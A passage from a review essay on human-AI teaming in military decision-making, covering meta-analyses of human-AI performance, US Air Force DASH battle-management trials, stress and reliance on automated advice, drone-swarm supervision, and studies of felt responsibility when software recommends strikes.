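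Adding more reviewers helps much less if they share errors. Ten reviewers who each have a d′ of 1.5 could together reach 4.7 if their errors were independent, but only 2.0 if the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.5. An armed force that has ten people read the same file therefore gains much less protection than it would from ten independent reviewers.

Shared errors can't explain the shortfall in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, because a computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots in the image. In military use, shared errors would probably lower the best performance a person and an aid could achieve together, and people would probably have the same difficulty reaching it.

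### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A negative g in the table means the combination did worse.

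| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
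| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the baseline, which was the better of the two working alone. The gain over this baseline on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the results relative to it were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions. The baseline may be slightly too high, because choosing the better of two scores after the fact tends to favour whichever was lucky.

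Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table with tasks from a single research team. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

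The ideal formula offers a simpler explanation for the hotel reviews, which is that a person can add less and do more harm as the machine's advantage over him grows. Someone who is right 55% of the time has a d′ of about 0.25, so even an ideal combination would raise the AI's 73% accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Almost any mistake in using the advice would therefore make the two together less accurate than the AI alone.

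Identifying a target is a decision between fixed options, so these results suggest that human review could reduce average accuracy when the software is more accurate than the reviewer. There may still be reason to keep the reviewer, because average accuracy counts every error equally, while an armed force may want a person mainly to stop rare and terrible ones. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it is useful to measure whether people perform better with AI than alone.

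Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having both judge everything. Only three of the experiments assigned each of them separate parts of the task in advance. Those experiments produced four results with an average gain of 0.22, which are too few to rule out chance.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps considerably with the earlier one, so this result is not evidence that combinations have got worse.

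Dividing the work was again associated with better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect of explanations. The experimenters did not vary these features independently, so studies that provided explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways.

The new analysis has other weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which is needed to compare the human-AI team with the better of the two working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the results apply more to a staff officer who drafts a plan with a language model than to an analyst who checks the boxes a classifier draws on drone video. The 2024 analysis is probably a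 better guide for the analyst.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Planning an attack involves creating options as well as choosing between them, so it might benefit more from AI than target identification does. The US Air Force has tested this in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At these events, software developers build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat. After the first sprint, in April 2025, a colonel who led the programme said machine support could cut decision time "dramatically" and improve decisions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

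DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for a target and an aircraft or other platform to carry it. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without assistance, built tools for them and then compared crews with and without the tools. In DASH 3, held that September, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling, cyber support and protection from air defences.

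The table gives the published results. The official accounts are the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The middle column comes from Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who spoke to a reporter for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

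| | DASH 2, official | DASH 2, General Claude | DASH 3, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for machines | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people | Not given | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Machines produced 30 times as many | 10 from the machine, 3 from people | Not given |
| Quality | Machines as accurate as people | Machine options not always viable | 97% valid from the best machines, 48% from people |

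The figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying recommendations were made "16-fold faster". The officers may have been describing different tools or measuring from different starting points. The large gain in speed is credible, but its exact size is not established.

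In the general's example of an option that would not have worked, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud and bad weather. He concluded that a person would have to check such options for the foreseeable future. According to the official account, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. Developers can easily find such an adjustment when they already know which recommendations failed, so a fair test would use new problems.

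More options also mean more to check. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output, and would probably look only at the solutions the software ranked highest.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures, but Henley's account leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge them, including the number of operators and problems, who decided whether an option was valid, and whether the judges knew which options came from a machine. The 97% is also the score of the best tools, not the average one. If all seven teams' tools produced valid options 90% of the time and judges scored 30 options from each, we would expect the best tool to score about 97% by luck alone.

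DASH 3 also did not show that the developers had solved the weather problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI, but the article does not describe how the team looked for them.

The most important omission is a validity score for people and machines working together. The scores for machine recommendations (97%) and human ones (48%) are separate, so they don't show whether operators improved the machines' options, rejected good ones or approved bad ones. The Air Force could probably investigate this, because researchers at its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2.

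Henley also writes that operators' trust grew over the two weeks. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, found some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a useful starting point. This is encouraging if she learned which parts needed fixing, but growing trust can also mean that people check less, as Vicente and Matute's participants seemed to.

The Air Force planned three more events for 2026, beginning in May, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics. Edwards (2026) reports in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* that one of them, MASH, combined tools from earlier sprints and brought in Space Force personnel. Host (2026) writes in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teaming. Speed is easier to measure than teaming,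 and there was little doubt about the gain in speed after 2025.

### Two predictions about pressure

DASH operators worked under time pressure but were in no danger. The stress of real danger could change how much people rely on a machine, and there are good arguments for either an increase or a decrease.

Checking a machine's recommendation takes time and attention, so a person short of both may simply accept it. Narrowed attention could make this more likely if the person notices the label on the screen but overlooks the details around it. But stress also makes people more rigid, so an operator who has spent years identifying vehicles by eye may go back to doing that and ignore a tool he got last month. The War Zone mentions a pilot who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

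How operators use a machine's answer under pressure may depend on when it appears. An operator who stops considering options early, as Keinan's threatened students did, will tend to accept the answer if it appears first, but may never look at it if it appears last. Habit also matters, because an operator who has approved a thousand recommendations in a row and falls back on habit will approve the next one.

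Relying more on a machine under pressure can also be the right response. Suppose an analyst and a machine both have a d′ of 2.0, so each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Under the simple model used earlier, halving the viewing time reduces the analyst's d′ to about 1.4 but doesn't affect the machine. The machine is now right in 63% of disagreements, and the analyst should follow it more often than before. If the enemy then disguises its vehicles and this reduces the machine's d′ to 1.0, the analyst should favour his own judgement, even with the shorter viewing time. An experiment that measures only how often people follow a machine therefore can't show whether pressure made their judgement worse.

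### An experiment with stressed officers

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) expected stress to make people rely more on an AI, and tested this at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*. Of their 80 participants, 75 were on active duty. A random half went through the Trier Social Stress Test described earlier, and the other half did a harmless version. Cortisol and anxiety rose only in the stressed group.

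Participants then tried to learn a repeating pattern of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. On each of 100 trials they chose the next number, saw an AI partner's choice and gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although the researchers had said both were right about 90% of the time. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only a randomly chosen half knew about the money, which was meant to motivate them. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's choice.

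People relied more on the better partner. Neither stress nor the money significantly affected reliance in the group as a whole, although stressed participants said they trusted both partners more.

The researchers found effects of stress only when they analysed the 63 men separately. Among men who did not know about the money, those under stress relied less on the better partner, the opposite of what McGuire and Bernkopf had predicted. Stress made no difference among men who knew about the money. The researchers suggest that stress makes people worse at noticing how well a partner performs unless they have a reason to pay attention.

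The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination of stress and payment included only about 16 men, and an analysis of several subgroups will often produce a significant result by chance. The 17 women were too few to show whether they differed from the men. The abstract reports that stress affected reliance on the better partner but omits that this applied only to men.

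Participants in McGuire and Bernkopf's study probably relied on both partners too little, whether or not they were stressed. They followed the weaker partner in 51% to 60% of disagreements. McGuire and Bernkopf describe this as in line with the partner's accuracy of 60%, and they also treat such a match as a sign of good judgement, but it is a poor strategy. Participants disagreed with their partners in 56% of trials, which implies that their own first choices were right only about half the time. In a disagreement, the weaker partner would then be right about 50% of the time and the participant about 33%, with both wrong in the rest. Unless participants could tell which of their own choices were sound, they should have followed even the weaker partner every time.

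### Deadlines and danger

McGuire and Bernkopf distinguish stress from a lack of time. They cite an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009), in which time pressure did increase reliance on automation. Together, the two studies may mean that deadlines increase reliance because they prevent checking, while fear of criticism has little effect by itself. But the studies also used different tasks and participants, so an experiment would have to vary stress and time separately to confirm this explanation.

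A recent review allows for both predictions. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) drew on earlier research and two workshops with experts in fields such as defence and healthcare. They warn that people who are short of time to deliberate can uncritically accept or reject a machine's support. They add that human control depends on when a decision is made and how long a person has to make it, as well as on who makes it.

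One proposal from Neerincx and colleagues is software that prompts operators to question its output and consider other interpretations. This might help a staff planning tomorrow's strikes, but a crew with a minute to decide would lose part of that minute to the prompt. The researchers recognise that such aids must demand little extra effort, but they report no new experiment testing whether the aids work under a deadline.

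Researchers have rarely studied operational stress and machine advice together. In the survival-school and Hell Week studies, people were under severe strain but had no machine adviser. Holbrook, Kahn, Dobos, Bartlett and their colleagues gave people advice that was sometimes wrong, but did not expose them to danger, exhaustion or planned sleep loss. McGuire and Bernkopf came closest to combining the two, with serving officers and unreliable AI partners, but their participants were afraid of making a bad impression, not of being attacked.

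Hard training would allow a better test without deceiving anyone. Researchers could repeat Morgan and colleagues' survival-school experiment with a target-checking task instead of the drawing test. They would test soldiers before, during and after the stress, and give a random half of them software that makes planted errors. Results from the soldiers without software would show how much stress reduces people's own accuracy. From that, the researchers could work out how much reliance on the software should change under stress and compare it with the actual change.

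## Supervising several machines and taking back control

The experiments on machine advice usually paired each person with one machine. Armed forces also want one person to supervise several machines at once, such as drones that mostly fly themselves. The supervisor has to notice which machine needs help, and may have to take over a task he has not been following.

### How many machines one person can supervise

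Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long it then needs from the operator. If the operator helps one machine at a time, the largest number he can supervise is

capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone flies for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. The operator's capacity is then 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones, because while one drone flies unattended, the operator has just enough time to help the other four.

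This assumes that he responds instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for the operator's attention:

capacity = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 10-second wait, capacity falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can supervise only three drones. To get back to five, engineers would have to build drones that fly unattended for 100 seconds instead of 60.

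An operator at full capacity also has no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. To stay below 70%, he could supervise only three, even if no drone ever had to wait for his attention.

The formula accounts for the operator's time but not the quality of his decisions. Suppose a drone finds a possible target after ten minutes of searching, and a careful check takes two minutes. By the formula, one operator can handle 6 drones. If he checks for only 30 seconds, the number rises to 21. An armed force that judged a system by the number of drones per operator would favour the rushed check.

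Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first estimated it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. The estimates were much longer than the times observed in use. Users often spotted an obstacle and redirected the robot before it got stuck, or set it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with harder ones. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can fly alone will therefore overstate how many drones one operator can supervise if operators don't trust the drones enough to leave them alone. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the user has to review them all, pick one and recall what it was doing.

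Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula with 12 people, nine of them serving officers or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. The researchers recorded how long participants spent solving each problem and how long other drones waited meanwhile. They also recorded the time when a drone needed help but the participant was doing nothing, which they attributed to a loss of situation awareness. These lapses accounted for 63% of all the delay in a session with seven unexpected events and 72% in a session with 13. Including the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which software participants used.

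One version of the software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Another version armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Even then, the delays cut predicted capacity by 36%.

Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Inactivity is also an imperfect sign of lost awareness, because someone who has noticed a problem may pause to think about it.

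### The OFFSET swarm trials

In trials run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one person commanded far more machines than these examples suggest. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the final exercise of the agency's OFFSET programme, held at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated, which usually numbered more than 100.

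Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these into an estimate of workload every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 usable estimates exceeded the overload threshold. In the busiest 35 minutes, when the commander was launching as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors, the figure was 16%. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

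These results are consistent with the formula because the commander directed vehicles in groups instead of helping them one at a time. The commander could choose a task, such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. For example, if a 30-second command keeps a group of ten vehicles busy for ten minutes and we treat each group as one machine, capacity is 600/30 + 1 = 21 groups, or 210 vehicles. The calculation fails once vehicles in the same group need separate help. In the trials, workload rose when the commander had to free blocked vehicles or find out which ones were out of action.

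Adams also told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research, which found that workload rose with the number of robots, had concentrated on ground vehicles. Ground vehicles have to deal with kerbs and other barriers, while drones often meet fewer obstacles.

The workload estimates are less solid than their number suggests. They come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The team could not fit an eye tracker with the headset, so it estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones.

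A more important limit for human oversight is that the commander did not have to identify anyone. Printed codes stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and each vehicle read a code and looked up its meaning. The trials show that one person can send 100 vehicles around a town, but not that the person would notice if one mistook a civilian for an enemy. Colleagues also helped the commander by changing batteries and watching for safety problems. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step towards gathering more data, not a final answer.

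### Losing track while monitoring

Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People can lose it because they have too much to do or because they only watch while a machine does the work.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and studied what happened when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness lost depended heavily on how much control the operator had kept. People who only monitor a machine may lose awareness because their vigilance declines, because they become complacent or because the machine gives them less feedback. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the switch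 from actively working on the information to passively receiving it.

"Out of the loop" here refers to a person's knowledge rather than their authority, so an officer who must approve every strike can still be out of the loop.

If passivity is the problem, giving the person part of the task should help. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved.

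*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four such levels in target detection. The 41 participants each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute missions. The drones photographed people on the ground, and the participant or the system had to label each person as friendly, neutral or enemy. At the end, participants chose a route free of enemies for a convoy.

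| Mode | Who labels the target | Targets correctly identified | Workload rating | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | The person, after a suggestion from the drone | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | The drone, but the person must confirm or change the label | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | The drone, and the person may change the label afterwards | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

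Participants identified more targets in the consent and veto modes than in the other two, with less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. But participants left a larger share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as the level of automation rose. That share was highest in the veto mode, where participants also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed.

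We estimate that that check made up for only about one of the drones' four errors in each mission, although participants knew that the drones were wrong about one time in ten. The drones missed two targets and mislabelled two in each mission, out of a total that the paper gives as 24 in one place and 26 in another. If missed targets count as errors, drones in the veto mode would have scored about 83% to 85% without human help. Participants raised this to 88.5%.

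Consent (human in the loop) and veto (human on the loop) had similar scores, but this does not show that they are equally safe for weapons, because participants could correct a label after the drone had filed it, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

The missions were also too short for vigilance to decline much, and most participants had little or no experience with drones. Rebensky and colleagues removed six people because their trust ratings or the number of photographs they took themselves were far from the average. These people may have checked much more or much less than others, so operators probably differ more widely than the remaining sample shows.

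The drones in this experiment made a few errors at a steady rate, while the navigation system in Endsley and Kiris's experiment failed outright. Together, the two studies suggest that more automation can improve routine results but leave people less able to cope when it fails.

A failure of this kind in war can be fatal within seconds. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They saw a symbol on a screen and received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. They had very little time, because waiting for better evidence meant risking a hit on their own position. In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot,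 after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, whereas the Patriot system misidentified aircraft and gave its crews the wrong result. When the system is wrong, requiring a person to approve the launch helps only if that person has other evidence and enough practice to use it quickly. A crew that has spent weeks watching the system sort aircraft correctly may have neither.

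### One unreliable drone in a group

When one drone in a group makes mistakes, the operator has to decide whether to keep trusting the others. Earlier laboratory research had found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all of them. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in experienced operators, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

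Thirteen fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, each time with four drones. They watched the drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. This increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three drones. Giving the drones different names and supposed capabilities made no clear difference.

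With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust, and Lyons said the result needs replication. The earlier experiments had not used real operators, so experience may explain why the pilots' trust did not appear to fall. But the simulator and the task also differed. A group of novices in the same simulator would have shown whether experience mattered.

Keeping trust in the other drones was the right response here, because they were reliable. In service, the right response would depend on the cause of the fault. If a drone misidentifies a lorry because its camera is dirty, its mistake is little reason to distrust the others. If the cause is software they all share, the others will probably make the same mistake, and a pilot who distrusts only the first drone will trust the others too much. The pilot often can't tell from the cockpit which kind of fault it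 is. A display that showed whether the fault lay in one drone's equipment or in the shared software would help him more than general advice to trust the drones more or less.

### Shifting tasks as workload changes

Designers can let the level of automation change during a mission. In adaptive task allocation, the machine takes over some of the work when the person is overloaded and hands it back when the pressure eases. This could limit the time a person spends merely watching. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier system that set its level of autonomy from live estimates of workload. Overall performance improved when the system was tested in a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft.

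*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in a simulator of the Rafale, a French fighter. Participants had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. They flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on themselves, or with an AI that recommended taking over the controls, which they could accept or refuse.

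| | No help | Autopilot | AI recommends taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload rating, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The order of the flights makes these results hard to interpret. Participants flew without help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and then repeated the sequence. The mission changed only in details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies, so practice would favour the AI, which came last each time. Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. The published averages fit eight flights in each mode, which would mean four people flying each mode twice. If each flight had three targets, participants missed 8 of 24 strikes without help, 3 with the autopilot and 2 with the AI, a difference of only one strike between the autopilot and the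 AI.

The AI took over altitude and heading. This could give a pilot more time to look at a target, and it leaves the decision to shoot with him. Having the AI identify targets as well would be riskier, because the pilot would lose track of the evidence he needs to judge whether its identification is correct.

Adaptive systems also need to detect when a person is overloaded, but fear can be mistaken for workload in sensor data. In the OFFSET trials, the algorithm sometimes rated one commander's physical workload as high when the commander was hardly moving, apparently because stress had raised heart rate and breathing. A system relying on such estimates might take work away from someone who was frightened but coping well. Asking the pilot's permission first, as the Rafale simulator did, avoids this but adds another decision at the busiest moment.

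An operator who takes a task back from a machine needs time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long their participants needed to reorient when they turned to a different drone. Suppose a machine takes over a task for 60 seconds and the operator then needs 20 seconds to catch up. He gains at most 40 seconds of free time, and for the 20 seconds after the handover he is responsible for a situation he does not yet understand. If the system switches every time his workload crosses a single threshold, he could spend much of the mission catching up. The system would switch less often if it handed work back at a lower workload than the one at which it took over, but he would then spend longer periods only watching.

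Paul and colleagues say their system could eventually take control without asking when time is too short for a human decision. The person would then lose the chance to refuse when he also has the least time to find out what the machine is doing.

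## Responsibility and moral judgement when a machine takes part

A pilot who lets an AI take over the controls, or an officer who approves a target that software has chosen, may later have to answer for the result. "Responsible" can mean several things in such a case. Felt responsibility is the person's experience of having caused the result. Attributed responsibility is the credit or blame that others assign to the person. Causal responsibility is how much the person's decision contributed to the result.

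A person can know that he acted without knowing whether his action caused the harm. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of a firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank. Each member knows that he pulled the trigger, but not whether his shot hit the prisoner. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation may also be unsure what difference he made, because he can't tell what he would have decided alone. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people may then excuse a harmful result by saying that the system decided.

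### Intentional binding

People's reports of how responsible they feel can be biased, because people like to take credit for good results and avoid blame for bad ones. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its outcome. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moves their finger. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

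In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used this method to study orders. Participants worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to give the victim a painful electric shock and earn some money, or another key to do neither. The agent chose freely in some rounds, and in others an experimenter told him which key to press. Either key produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. In an earlier experiment of this kind, agents estimated the delay at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 426 when they followed orders.

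The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium. Orders lengthened the civilians' estimates (a moderate effect, d = 0.61) but made no reliable difference to the cadets'. Whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders did not matter. The second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Orders lengthened the senior cadets' estimates about as much as the civilians' (d = 0.60) but made no reliable difference to those of the first-year cadets or the privates.

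Caspar and colleagues conclude that life as a subordinate weakens the sense of agency even when a soldier is free to choose, and that officer training may restore it. The time estimates do not fully support this. The researchers expressed each estimate relative to the same person's average, to allow for people who tend to guess high or low. A cadet who always felt in control would then score about zero whether choosing freely or following orders, and so would one who never did. The estimates therefore show that orders made less difference to subordinates' sense of agency, but do not clearly show whether it was always low or always high.

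Brain recordings in the second study showed a strong early response to the tone in senior cadets and a weak one in privates, with or without orders. This suggests that privates paid less attention to the results of their actions. But the strength of this response also varies with education, and senior cadets had a master's degree while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that training caused the difference. It does give some evidence against the idea that the army simply retains people with a strong sense of agency, since the first-year cadets who stayed had a weaker one than those who left.

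Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, found a reduced sense of agency both in people who received orders and in people who gave them. Felt responsibility therefore does not simply pass from the person who obeys to the person who commands, and it is possible that nobody in a chain of command feels that they caused the result.

### Machine advice in simulated drone strikes

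A recommendation from software might have an effect similar to that of an order. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) found that binding, a measure of the sense of agency, weakened as automation in a flight simulator increased.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in life-and-death decisions. Thirty-one Belgian cadets played drone operators. A radar-like grid showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, for example, an attack would kill four allies on average, one fewer than if the cadet left the enemy alone.

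| What the software did | Choices with the lowest expected losses | Felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the danger zone | 94.1% | 84.1 |
| Marked the zone and rated the risk | 92.6% | 71.7 |
| Marked the zone and recommended whether to attack | 95.8% | 58.6 |

Felt responsibility fell by about 25 points between the first row and the last, but binding did not change significantly. Perhaps the cadets' experience of acting stayed the same and only their opinion about who was responsible changed. They may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since each cadet gave only one rating after each block of rounds, knowing how much help he had just received.

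Binding was weaker in rounds that put allies at risk, which surprised the researchers. They caution that a programming flaw may have spread the three delays unevenly between types of round. The flaw can't explain why binding stayed the same across the levels of help, because each level used every delay equally often.

Cadets felt least responsible in the block where they made the best choices, so a lower sense of responsibility did no visible harm here. People who feel less responsible may check advice less carefully and miss errors, but the experiment did not test this risk because the software never gave bad advice.

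The same team added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a drone strike, with or without a recommendation from an AI, and rated their responsibility after every decision. Ratings averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. They averaged 73.3 with the 15-second limit and 70.8 with the 4-second limit. Both differences were statistically reliable but small on a 200-point scale.

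Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI. They report no such effect, but they measured only how often participants attacked. If the AI recommended an attack half the time, someone who followed every recommendation could attack just as often as someone who ignored them all. The researchers cite better evidence from Tatasciore and Loft, whose participants caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25.

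### The dispute over binding

Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency. They think people judge two events to be closer together in time when they believe that one caused the other, whether or not anyone intended it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found comparable binding without an intended action, and others in which intention had only a small effect. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, note that binding also occurs when people watch someone else act. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) describes a growing body of research that favours causation over intention as the explanation.

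*Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) also found no reliable correlation between binding and people's answers to a questionnaire on their sense of agency, in either patients or healthy people. However, *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) cites substantial research in which binding appeared only after voluntary actions.

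The causal account fits the drone experiment well. The cadet's key press caused the tone at every level of help, so binding should have stayed the same, and it did. The account does not explain as easily why binding changed under orders in Caspar's civilians, whose key press caused the tone and the shock with or without orders. They heard an instruction only in the rounds with orders, which might have affected their sense of time, but Caspar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gave spoken instructions in both conditions and still found the effect.

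Orders therefore probably affect binding in some way, though the reason is unsettled. Binding would be a poor basis for judging an individual soldier, and there is no evidence that a soldier with stronger binding is more likely to refuse an illegal order. Caspar and colleagues wanted to study this but couldn't, because almost nobody in their experiments disobeyed.

### Moral advice from a robot

Software can also influence which considerations a person weighs. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who spent three months on a course with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a simulated command post. The cadets were randomly assigned either a humanoid robot (41 cadets) or a human (21 cadets).

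At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose one of five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadets minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they made a third choice.

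| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 21 | 41 |
| Changed their choice after the first recommendation | 10 (48%) | 20 (49%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite recommendation | 10 | 18 |

The robot and the human were about equally persuasive in this sample. But with so few cadets, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. Cadets received the advice in writing in both cases, so the robot's face and voice could have influenced them only through what they remembered of the previous months.

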